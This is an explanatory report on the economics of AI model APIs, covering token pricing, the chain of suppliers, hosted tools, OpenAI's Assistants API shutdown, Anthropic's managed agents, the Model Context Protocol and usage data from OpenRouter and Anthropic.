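# The economics of AI model APIs: pricing, products and dependence for developers

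## What a model API sells and who stands between the model and the user

A model API is a paid service that lets one company's program use an AI model running on another company's computers. API stands for application programming interface, a defined way for one program to send requests to another. The models sold this way are foundation models, which their makers train for general use, so the same model can summarise a contract, translate a menu or write computer code. A firm can add such features to its software without training or possessing a model. Its program sends text over the internet to a seller such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and receives text back, and the seller charges for the amount of text sent and received. OpenAI set the pattern for this business in June 2020.

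### One request, from prompt to charge

The simplest request in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, contains the name of a model (Claude Opus 5.5), a limit on the length of the reply, and the message "Hello, Claude". Anthropic's servers format the request for the model, split the text into small pieces called tokens, and run the model on them. Engineers call this step inference, to distinguish it from training, the long and expensive process that produced the model. The model generates its reply one token at a time, and the servers turn the tokens back into text. The reply in this example is "Hello!", and the response also includes the metered usage, which is 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens.

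Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The greeting therefore costs 12 × $4/1,000,000 plus 6 × $20/1,000,000, or $0.000168, so a dollar buys nearly 6,000 such greetings.

A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token of English text averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) has a short example. Tiktoken, the company's program for splitting text, divides the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens:

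t | ik | token | is | great | !

The everyday words stay whole and the unusual name breaks into three tokens because of how engineers build the list of possible tokens. They start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, so common strings end up as single tokens and rare ones do not. The two words "Hello, Claude" come to 12 tokens partly because the servers add their own markers around each message. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) put those markers at seven tokens per count for one Claude model.

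The same teaching page counts the tokens in one sentence, a request for a train ticket to Tokyo, in seven languages and with three token lists. The English version took 13 tokens with all three. The Arabic version took 34 with the list OpenAI used for GPT-4, 32 with Claude Sonnet 4.6's list and 19 with OpenAI's newer list for GPT-5. One sentence is a thin sample and the ratios will vary from text to text, but it shows that the amount of text in a token depends on the language and the model, which matters to anyone selling outside the English-speaking world. Two sellers with the same price per million tokens may charge different amounts for the same paragraph. Some models also generate reasoning tokens, which are working notes on the way to an answer, and the seller bills for these even when the customer cannot see them.

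The context window is the limit on how much text a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. In most current Claude models it holds a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*.

Working memory is a slightly misleading comparison, though, because the model normally retains nothing between requests. To continue a conversation, the developer's program has to resend all of it. In Anthropic's guide, the second turn, "Can you describe LLMs to me?", counts as 30 input tokens because the earlier greeting and reply are sent with it. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, a conversation of twenty exchanges is 10,000 tokens long, but by the end the program has resent 95,000 tokens of old history. Providers discount repeated text, and Anthropic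 is testing a version in which its servers hold the conversation, though only for five minutes after the last request.

Resending matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes them as "autonomous systems that perceive, reason, and act on behalf of human principals". Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* illustrates the process with a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's program sends the question together with a description of a weather lookup tool. The model replies with a request to use the tool, with "Paris" filled in. The program, not the model, then looks up the temperature and sends the result back along with everything that came before, and the model writes the answer. Answering this one question takes two calls to the API. An agent that repairs a piece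 of software may repeat this loop many times, reading files and running tests, and each round resends the record of the earlier ones.

### The chain of suppliers

Between the model and the person who reads its answer there can be several firms. The table sets out the places in the chain.

| Place in the chain | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model creator | Trains the model and sets the terms on which others may use it | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek |
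| Inference provider | Runs models on its own or rented computers and sells the output by the token | Together AI, Cerebras, Groq |
| Cloud platform | Rents out computing of every kind and sells access to models beside it | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud |
| Aggregator | Gives access to many models and providers through one account | OpenRouter |
| Application developer | Builds a product or an internal tool on the model | Software firms, corporate IT departments |
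| End user | Uses the product, often without knowing which model is behind it | Consumers, employees |

How many of these firms a request passes through depends largely on who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The creator of a closed model does not publish them, so customers can only rent the model from the creator or from a firm that has made a deal with it. The creator of an open-weight model, often called "open source", publishes the weights under a licence, and any inference provider may then compete to offer the model. Meta and DeepSeek have mostly released open-weight models, and OpenAI, which otherwise sells closed models, released an open-weight one in the summer of 2025.

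*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks this market through 2025 using data from OpenRouter. Over the year, the number of inference providers rose from 27 to 90 and the number of model creators from 43 to 85. Most of the newcomers worked with open-weight models, and some popular open models were available from more than twenty providers. Still, open models accounted for less than 30 percent of tokens. The data cover only OpenRouter's customers and leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI, so they are better evidence of how easily providers can enter the market than of which have the most business.

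Some companies fill several of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models, runs them on its own cloud, sells that cloud to others, and offers Gemini directly to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell them through their own APIs, but they also make finished products, ChatGPT and Claude, that compete with their API customers' products for some of the same users. Both also depend on the big cloud platforms, and Demirer and colleagues think it likely that both run their own APIs on those platforms' computers. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and is its main supplier of computing for training. It also resells Anthropic's models and trains competing models of its own.

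Until recently, these alliances determined which models a developer could buy on which cloud. In the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, Amazon and Google sold Anthropic's models and Microsoft sold OpenAI's. Microsoft later added Anthropic's. On 28 April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were going on sale through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, one day after OpenAI and Microsoft revised a partnership that had tied most OpenAI services to Azure. Amazon (2026) has since added each new generation of OpenAI's models, up to GPT-6 Astra in September. In July it said that it charged the same as OpenAI for the GPT-5.6 models and counted purchases towards customers' existing spending commitments on its cloud. For a company with a large Amazon contract, meeting that commitment may matter more than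 the matching price.

One model can therefore reach developers by many routes. Anthropic's price list includes at least six for Claude: its own API, two through Amazon, two through Google and one through Microsoft. The two Amazon routes differ in which company runs the model, and so in which one a developer needs to contact when it stops working. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the model, sets regional prices and sends the invoice. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model and Amazon only passes on the bill.

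### Before and after June 2020

In 2018, a firm that wanted software to sort customer emails into complaints, orders and questions would typically collect thousands of old emails, pay people to label them, train a model on the labelled examples and run a server to host it. If the firm later wanted summaries as well, it had to start mostly from scratch with new data. Cloud companies sold ready-made services for a few common jobs such as translation, but each service did only one job.

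Using an early general model took engineering. AI Dungeon, a text game in which a model improvises the adventure around what the player types, had to run its own copy of a model, which IPS News' *OpenAI makes an all-purpose API for its text-based AI capabilities* called clumsy. After OpenAI opened its API, the game could send the player's words to OpenAI instead.

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020. Unlike AI systems built for a single use, it offered a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface to models of the GPT-3 family, then OpenAI's newest (OpenAI, 2020). A developer could "program" the model by putting a few examples of the desired result into the prompt. The firm with the emails could now paste in three labelled emails, add a fourth without a label, and ask the model to continue. OpenAI said that success varied with the difficulty of the task. Customers could still train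 the model further on their own examples, but they no longer had to.

OpenAI began charging for its API on 1 October 2020. When the API launched that June, only approved customers had access, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that they would pay nothing for the first two months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain't cheap*, $100 a month bought two million tokens and $400 bought ten million, with extra tokens at 8 or 6 cents per thousand depending on the plan. Six cents per thousand is the $60 per million often given as the opening price, though a customer who used exactly ten million tokens paid $40 per million. The $60 price is often misdated to June 2020, as in Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which starts a price series there. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, still cost 6 cents per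 thousand tokens until OpenAI cut the price to 2 cents in September 2022, as The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* records. Anyone had been able to sign up since the waiting list ended in November 2021.

OpenAI gave three reasons for renting out its models rather than publishing them. The income would pay for research. Few firms could run models that large, so an API would make them available to smaller businesses. And an API would let the company respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access, which is impossible once others have downloaded the weights. Developers had to pass a review before putting an application into production, and OpenAI promised to cut off harmful ones. The third reason is a fair one, but the same control meant that every product built on the API depended from the first day on OpenAI's continuing permission.

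### A low cost to start and a charge on every use

Ordinary software is expensive to write but cheap to supply. Once a word processor exists, another customer costs its maker a download and perhaps a little server time. A foundation model is also expensive to make. Du gives a range of $1 million to $400 million for training one, and Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that only very wide use can earn back such sums. But a model costs more to supply than a word processor, because every token takes processor time, memory and electricity. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, says the company bills by the token because tokens "represent the underlying cost to our systems".

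An API divides these two costs between two businesses. The creator pays to train the model and recovers the cost gradually from everybody's fees. The application developer does no training and can build a working prototype in an afternoon for less than the price of lunch, but then pays for each use for as long as the product exists. Du adds that a token is used up as it is bought and that nobody can store or resell it. This is true of tokens but not quite of access, which clouds and aggregators resell every day, so Du goes too far in concluding that the market has no room for middlemen to trade.

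Suppose an ordinary help feature sends 1,500 tokens with each question, including background material, and gets back 300. On Claude Opus 5.5, without discounts, that costs 1.2 cents. A user who asks twenty questions a day costs the developer $7.20 a month, and one who asks two hundred costs $72. On Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, the same two users cost 18 cents and $1.80 a month. With a conventional help page, the difference in cost between them would be negligible.

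## How model capabilities were turned into products

The API that OpenAI opened in 2020 could only continue a piece of text. Developers built everything else their applications needed, including the record of earlier messages and the code that looked things up. Over the next six years, OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors took over much of that work and sold it as additional products. By late 2026, developers could still pay for a model's output alone, but they could also rent an agent that works for hours on the provider's machines.

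### From continuing text to holding a conversation

Developers made a chatbot out of a completion model by writing the conversation as a script, with "Customer:" or "Assistant:" in front of each line, and sending the whole script to the API. The model often went on to write the customer's next line too, so the developer's program had to cut off the reply before that line. The provider ran the model and charged for tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for programmers, now marks this interface "legacy".

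OpenAI soon added two products for customers with a lot of text of their own. The first was embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from passages of text. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A firm could send each page of its manual to the API once and store the lists. When a customer asked a question, the firm converted the question too and pasted the closest-matching pages into the prompt. The provider charged a small fee per token for the conversion. Developers were responsible for storing and searching the lists, which created a business for sellers of vector databases, such as Pinecone, that find the nearest lists among millions. Lists from different embedding models are not comparable, so a firm that changes models has to convert its whole archive again.

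Fine-tuning, the other product, continues a model's training on the customer's own examples. The provider runs the training and hosts the resulting private version. For the firm that wanted its emails sorted, 2,000 labelled emails of 500 tokens each make a million tokens. OpenAI charges $25 for one training pass over them with GPT-4.1, then $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens to use the fine-tuned model. But OpenAI is closing this product. It stopped taking new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing ones will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning. Some developers write better prompts instead, and others turn to firms that train open-weight models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Anthropic*,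 a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

In March 2023 OpenAI introduced a format in which developers sent a list of messages instead of a single script. Each message was labelled as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. OpenAI's servers did the formatting and detected where a reply ended, and the company still charged by the token. Other providers copied the format so closely that many of them accept a request written for OpenAI once the developer changes the address, key and model name.

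### Calling tools and running them

Chat models returned prose, which ordinary programs handle badly. A developer who wanted weather lookups had to instruct the model to write something like "LOOKUP: Paris", write code to find that line, and deal with replies that didn't follow the format. Function calling, which OpenAI added in June 2023, made this reliable enough to build on by having the model write its request in a fixed form that a program can read.

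Structured output applies the same idea to ordinary answers. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields the answer must have and what each may contain. As the model replies, the server works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result and rules out the rest. If the schema allows only "complaint", "order" or "question", the model cannot return "probably a complaint", though it can still return the wrong one of the three. Developers had built open-source libraries such as Guardrails partly to check and repair malformed replies, and structured output took over the simplest part of that work.

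Neither feature carries a separate fee, but both add tokens. In autumn 2025, Anthropic added 346 tokens of instructions to a typical Claude Sonnet 4.5 request that offered the model tools, on top of the tools' own descriptions. At the time, the price was $3 per million tokens, so those instructions cost about a tenth of a cent per request. When an agent ran, the same charge would recur at every step unless a discount for repeated text applied.

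Function calling still leaves the developer's program to run the function, but with hosted tools the provider runs it. When a developer turns on web search, the provider's servers run the search, add the results to the prompt and let the model continue, all within one API call. Providers soon did the same for searching a customer's files and running code. The table gives OpenAI's current charges for these services and for live voice.

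| Hosted service | What the developer ran before | OpenAI's charge, besides tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | A contract with a search company and code to fetch and trim pages | $10 per 1,000 searches |
| File search | Embeddings, a vector database and retrieval code | $0.10 per gigabyte per day after the first, plus $2.50 per 1,000 searches |
| Code execution | A sealed-off virtual computer for programs the model writes | $0.03 to $1.92 per 20 minutes, depending on memory |
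| Live voice | Speech recognition, a text model and speech synthesis in a chain | $0.05 per active minute, $0.02 per minute on standby |

A company with 11 gigabytes of manuals and 20,000 questions a month would pay about $30 a month for storage and $50 for searches. The tokens can easily cost more than the tool. Anthropic's price page from autumn 2025 has a sample bill for a reply with one web search and 6,039 output tokens. At Sonnet 4.5's rates, the tokens in that example cost about 12 cents and the search cost 1 cent.

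Vector databases, search services and rented sandboxes now compete with built-in tools that developers can turn on with an option in the API request. They keep an advantage where a customer has a very large archive, or wants to use the same files with models from several companies, because a file store at OpenAI works with OpenAI's models.

Older voice products chained three models, which transcribed the caller's speech, generated a reply and read it aloud. The delays added up, and transcription lost the caller's tone of voice. Newer models take in and produce audio directly, which takes work away from companies that specialise in transcription or speech generation. Firms that carry live audio between a caller and a server, such as LiveKit, gained customers. At OpenAI's rate for its GPT-Live models, a ten-minute call costs 50 cents if the session is active throughout, and OpenAI charges separately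 for the model and tools working behind the voice.

Computer use lets a model operate software that has no API. The developer's program sends a screenshot, the model returns an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and the program carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. Companies had long automated such work with scripts that replayed fixed clicks and broke when a button moved. A model can find the moved button, so it now competes with the products of companies that sell those scripts. Developers pay only for tokens, but computer use consumes many of them. Under Anthropic's autumn 2025 pricing, the instructions and tool description took about 1,200 tokens, before the first screenshot. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a sales page for businesses, promises an end to building custom integrations. That is believable for occasional tasks in old software, but a direct connection, where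 one exists, avoids paying for a screenshot at every step.

### Stored conversations and the end of the Assistants API

A provider that sells only tokens is easy to replace. The developer holds the instructions, conversation history and tools, and can send the same messages to a competitor and compare the answers. Some prompts will need rewording, but there is no data to retrieve from the old provider. Once the provider also stores the conversations and files and runs the tools, a developer who wants to leave has to export the data, replace the provider's storage and tools, and test the whole product again.

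This gives providers another reason, besides the extra fees, to move up the layers. That motive is an inference from their incentives, since the companies themselves talk about convenience. The convenience is real, as many developers would rather not run a vector database. But customers can come to depend heavily on such a service. When OpenAI closed its Assistants API, everyone who used it had to rebuild.

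OpenAI released the Assistants API as a beta in November 2023. The developer created an "assistant", which combined a model, instructions and tools, and a "thread", in which OpenAI stored the messages. A "run" applied the assistant to the thread. Developers no longer had to resend the conversation history with every message, but they still paid for it because the model processed it again on each run.

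In March 2025 OpenAI introduced the Responses API as the successor to Assistants, which it said it aimed to end in the first half of 2026. A passage from OpenAI's documentation, copied into the forum thread *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, promised a guide that would let developers "preserve all their data". OpenAI gave formal notice in August 2025, in *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025), and allowed users one more year. It explained that Assistants dated from before reasoning models, that Responses now had the same features, and that Responses already handled more tokens than the ordinary chat interface. Assistants closed on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* pairs the old parts with the new ones.

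| Assistants API | Responses API | What changed for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Prompt | Developers create it by hand in OpenAI's dashboard and no longer by program |
| Thread | Conversation | It stores tool calls and their results as well as messages |
| Run | Response | One request returns one result, where a program used to check every second or so whether a run had finished |
| Run step | Item | One kind of record covers messages, tool calls and outputs |

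Renaming was easier than the other changes. OpenAI also left developers' own code to trim long histories, manage the tool loop and retry after failures. To bring over old conversations, developers had to fetch each thread's messages page by page, relabel every piece of text as input or output, and create a new conversation from them. The guide contains a short script for this, but the command that fetches the messages stopped working at the shutdown. Developers who had kept their own copies could still convert them, but despite the promise about data, those who had relied on OpenAI's storage and missed the date could no longer retrieve their messages.

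Some developers on OpenAI's forum disputed that the new API had the same features. One had a product that created assistants automatically, which the dashboard did not allow. Another missed the old setting that limited how much history went into each run, and therefore its cost. Others thought the complaints naive, since Assistants had never left beta and maintenance is part of the job. People who post on a support forum are not a fair sample of customers, and OpenAI has not published how many products the change affected. But the posts show that it reached people who had never chosen the Assistants API. One developer in the *Assistants API beta deprecation* thread had clients who used their own assistants through the developer's app. On the help forum of Zoho, a maker of business software, a customer posted OpenAI's email under the title *Deprecation Notice* and asked what it meant for users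 of Zoho's OpenAI integration.

Developers who followed the guide promptly then had to move again. On 3 June 2026, before Assistants had closed, OpenAI announced that it would shut down prompts, the replacement for assistants, on 30 November. *Migrate from prompt objects* tells developers to move the prompt's contents into their application code. OpenAI's June announcement also ended Agent Builder, a visual tool for laying out an agent's steps that OpenAI had launched only eight months earlier (*Introducing AgentKit*, 2025), and its hosted product for testing prompts and models, whose users it directed to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. A developer warned in *Deprecation notice: Agent Builder* that users could export their work only while the dashboard was still running.

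OpenAI's decision to close its hosted dashboard products suggests that keeping customers by storing their things was not its only aim. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, about the end of prompts, one developer noted that the closures pushed work back into customers' code. The developer thought this meant more work, but also "nothing hosted left for them to deprecate later".

OpenAI still hosts a great deal for developers. It deletes single responses after 30 days by default, but conversations in the Responses API have no 30-day limit. OpenAI's hosted tools for GPT-6 Astra also run through the Responses API, and OpenAI advises developers moving to GPT-6.1 Terra to transfer their tool calls there from the chat interface. One reason is that Responses can preserve a model's hidden reasoning tokens from one turn to the next. Customers cannot take that reasoning to another company's model.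 Independent software has had to adapt. For example, LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and many model APIs, automatically converts chat-style requests for GPT-6 Astra into Responses requests when they combine tools with reasoning.

### Agents on the provider's machines

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the company's 2023 API as "tokens in, tokens out". A developer who wanted an agent had to write the harness, the program around the model that runs the tool loop, manages the context window and recovers from errors. In 2025 Anthropic released the harness from its coding agent, Claude Code, as a kit that developers could run themselves. With Claude Managed Agents, now in public beta, Anthropic runs the harness itself and stores more for the customer than OpenAI's Assistants API did.

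The customer defines an agent (a model, a prompt, tools and limits on what it may do) and an environment, which is the container where its code runs. Each task is a session. Anthropic keeps the harness separate from the container and records every model call, tool call and result in a log outside both. If a container fails, the harness can resume the session from the log. Passwords and access keys stay in a separate store, so an attacker who tricks the model into running malicious code does not find them in the container. The separation also lets the model start work before the container is ready, which cut the median wait for the first token by about 60 percent in Anthropic's tests.

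Anthropic argues that a harness needs constant adjustment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its tasks as the context window filled up, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have the problem, and the resets were no longer needed. Developers who build their own harness have to discover such changes after each release, while Managed Agents customers leave this to Anthropic. The example supports Anthropic's argument for Claude, but it also means that the harness fits one company's models, and a customer who wants to try another company's model has to find or write a different harness. Trilogy AI's commentary *The Plumbing Wars* contrasts this with Microsoft, whose tools for building agents work with models from several companies.

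Anthropic charges normal token rates for its managed agents, plus $0.08 for each hour that a session is active, according to its launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*. Idle sessions are free, but some of the usual API discounts do not apply (Kaur, 2026, *Claude Managed Agents Pricing*). An agent running continuously for 30 days would incur $57.60 in session fees. If an agent on Claude Opus 5.5 processes a million input tokens and writes 50,000 in an hour, the tokens cost $5 without discounts, and the session fee adds less than 2 percent. Anthropic probably gains more from the large number of tokens that agents use than from the fee. Usage-based sales made up 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

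Early customers of Anthropic's agent service include the workplace software firms Notion and Asana. At Sentry, which makes tools for finding software faults, a single engineer connected the debugging product to a Claude agent that writes the repair, in weeks instead of months. Anthropic chose these examples, and they show how quickly the products launched, not what they cost to run a year later. Companies that rent out sandboxes or sell software for managing agents lose some business to Anthropic's service, but they keep customers who want to change models freely or who will not leave session logs with Anthropic. Anthropic lets customers in the second group run the code on their own machines, although the harness and the log stay with Anthropic.

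### Models set up for one profession

In September 2026 OpenAI began selling a model already set up for legal work. Riley (2026) explains in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* that the product is the ordinary GPT-6 Astra with instructions for legal analysis and a search index of more than 230 million web addresses, covering American case law, statutes and regulations. Previously a legal software company would have licensed or collected those documents, built the index and written the instructions itself.

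On 200 questions from a legal research test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, Astra for Law answered 54 percent correctly, against 38.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. OpenAI charges the same for both, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but only approved customers can use the legal version. Its first API customers include the legal AI companies Harvey and Legora, which also compete with it. A security version, GPT-6 Cyber, costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra and also requires approval.

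The launch of Astra for Law brought sellers of legal tools both new competition and a new sales channel. OpenAI released it with 26 plug-ins that connect ChatGPT to partners' products, such as the document system iManage. Companies that relied mainly on a good prompt and an index of public law have lost most of their advantage. OpenAI has to go through the companies that hold law firms' own files to reach those files, so these companies are better placed.

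### A shared plug for tools

Connecting AI applications to other companies' systems used to mean writing a separate connector for each pair. Ten AI applications and twenty business systems could need 200 connectors. If they all follow a common standard, each needs only one, for a total of 30. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024.

The owner of a system, such as a company's document archive, runs a small program called an MCP server, which lists its tools and describes each one. The AI application fetches the list and shows it to the model. When the model returns a request for a tool, the application sends the server a message in a standard form. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog, the message names the tool "search" and supplies one argument, "otters". The server runs the tool and returns the result.

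Rival companies adopted the protocol quickly. A year after its launch, it had more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). There are far fewer users than downloads because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but the growth is still striking.

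MCP makes the connector portable. A firm that has built a server for its archive can use it with Claude, with OpenAI's models through the Responses API, or with any other application that supports the standard. But if the firm changes provider, its stored conversations, its agent's memory and any access keys it placed in the provider's store remain on the old provider's servers, and the hosted tools belong to that provider. The firm may even need to rewrite the descriptions of its own tools, because wording that leads one model to choose the right tool can fail with another.

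A shared standard does not spare developers from rebuilding either. MCP began as a way for an application to communicate with a program on the same computer (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and early versions kept a session open between the two. That suited a desktop, but a company serving thousands of customers from many machines had to send each customer's requests to the machine that held their session, or give all the machines shared storage. The version of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol, so any machine can answer any request. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes how the change affects advertising companies that had built servers on the old design.

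In the new version, a server that needs to keep information between calls gives the model a reference, which the model includes in its next request. The information stays on the tool owner's server, whichever company's model sends the reference.

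## Who builds on model APIs and what they build

Anyone with a payment card can buy most of these products, so the customers range from students with a weekend project to banks. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI said that 4 million developers had built with its models and that its API processed more than 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 60 trillion a week. The 4 million presumably include many people who tried the API once and stopped. The most detailed public evidence on what developers build comes from OpenRouter and Anthropic, which have different customers and count them differently.

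### What the two sellers can see

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. They work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They had no access to the prompts or replies, so they relied on labels to identify uses. OpenRouter produced the labels by running about 0.25 percent of requests through a Google text classifier. Customers consented to this in return for a discount. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so the labels for programming prompts, which often exceed 20,000 tokens, depend on the opening lines.

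OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025, about an eleventh of the weekly rate OpenAI had announced for its API two months earlier.

For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index reports, Anthropic (2026) had Claude sort a million transcripts from its own API, all from one week in November 2025. Each transcript is a single prompt and its reply, because Anthropic could not link one API request to the next. The sample leaves out customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service, but it includes traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, which by February 2026 made up a large share of the sample. Some of the usage that looks like the work of outside developers therefore comes from Anthropic's own product.

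### Programming, office work and role-play

Programming is the largest use in both datasets. Aubakirova and colleagues report that its share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 11 percent in early 2025 to more than 50 percent that November. The starting figure is less certain because consistent labeling only began in May. In Anthropic's sample, computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, made up 46 percent of transcripts by one count in the report and 52 percent by another. Fixing software errors accounted for about one transcript in ten.

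Office and administrative work made up 13 percent of Anthropic's API transcripts, up three percentage points in three months. Among individual tasks, writing personalised cold sales emails made up 0.47 percent of transcripts, building and maintaining invoice systems 0.24 percent, and sorting emails into fixed categories 0.23 percent. Customer service, such as answering questions about payments and bills, is also common in the API data. In the March edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) found that sales outreach and programs that watch financial markets and suggest trades had each at least doubled their share between November and February.

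Role-play hardly appears in Anthropic's account of its API, where 74 percent of use was for work. On OpenRouter, role-play made up about 52 percent of the tokens that went to open-weight models. The category covers games, conversations with invented characters, interactive fiction and adult material. Aubakirova and colleagues think open models attract this traffic partly because their content filters are looser. Closed models served about 70 percent of role-play tokens in May 2025 and 42 percent by the autumn. Translation, general questions and education made up much smaller shares of open-model use.

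These percentages depend heavily on whether one counts tokens or requests. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026, sorts API keys (the passwords that identify a customer's program) by behavior. It scores each key from 0 to 1 on seven signals, including how often it uses tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Keys that score 0.5 or more count as agentic, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed. The two main groups behaved very differently in October 2026.

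| | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |
| Average turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Share of requests that used a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median gap between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |

In November, agentic keys accounted for 79 percent of tokens and 54 percent of spending but only 21 percent of requests. At October's averages, an agent that made 100 requests used as many tokens as a translation feature that made almost 2,500. Because agents resend so much text, a ranking by tokens puts coding agents far ahead of products that may have more users. The labels are also imprecise, since a person may be closely supervising an agentic key, and a support chatbot that serves thousands of people through one key could count as human.

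### Which uses need the strongest models

In Demirer and colleagues' 2025 data, programmers mostly used models close to the strongest on sale, while role-play and translation mostly used considerably weaker ones. When the researchers ranked tokens by the measured intelligence of the model that processed them, even the token at the 90th percentile had gone to a model well below the best available.

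Errors accumulate in programming, which may explain much of this difference. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to repair a program and any wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds 82 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds 36 percent of the time. The gap is smaller in practice because real agents can run tests and undo some mistakes. Still, a small difference in reliability matters more in a long task than in a short one such as translating a menu.

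Customers also pay for stronger models when the work is more valuable. Anthropic's March report matched tasks to the American occupations that usually involve them. For every extra $10 in an occupation's hourly wage, the share of API use that went to Opus, then Anthropic's strongest class of model, rose by 2.8 percentage points, about twice the increase in its chat product. Developers choose a model for each job in code and pay by the token, whereas chat subscribers can easily keep the default model.

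Developers now use open-weight models for some of the demanding work that once went only to closed models. Open-weight models handled less than a third of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, but OpenRouter put their share at 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026 and attributes the change largely to agents. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated in August that 84 percent of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that were not state of the art, and that the six models with most of the traffic delivered about 77 percent of frontier performance at 2.5 percent of the price of Claude Fable 5. The token share is measured, but it depends on which models Tunguz counts as state of the art. The performance figure is harder to use, because a model with 77 percent of the top benchmark score may finish far fewer than 77 percent of the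 long jobs that the top model can. Tunguz also notes that frontier models are still better at software architecture and security design.

### Delegation and dialogue

API customers hand over whole tasks much more often than chat users do. In its January report, Anthropic classes an exchange as "directive" if the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. It found that 64 percent of API transcripts were directive, compared with 32 percent of conversations in Claude's chat product. The API share rises to about three-quarters if it includes exchanges in which the user only passes back feedback, such as an error message. In Anthropic's first analysis of API traffic, in 2025, that broader share was 77 percent.

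Delegated tasks can be simple. Anthropic's example is translating a paragraph into French, which a user can hand over entirely but which leaves Claude little to decide. Claude estimated that the typical API task would take a person 1.7 hours without AI, compared with 3.1 hours for a chat task. It judged 49 percent of the API tasks successful, compared with 67 percent of the chat tasks. Anthropic suggests that chat has an advantage because people can clarify and correct as they go. Some API tasks may also have been judged unsuccessful because the transcript came from the middle of an agent's work and left out the next step.

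The same weakness makes the trend hard to interpret. Automation in the API sample "decreased sharply" by February 2026, according to the March report. But Claude Code's share of the traffic grew over the same months, and Claude Code breaks one coding job into many small calls that the classifier labels separately. The fall in automation may partly reflect Claude Code's growing share.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article contained a single human prompt, while the median conversation in its chat and desktop products took 13 rounds. Claude Code sessions were also more autonomous than those conversations when both used the same class of model. This suggests that a product's design affects how much its users delegate. Developers control that design even when another company supplies the model.

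### Why the Census figure is not a count of API customers

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, based on the AI supplement to a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used it.

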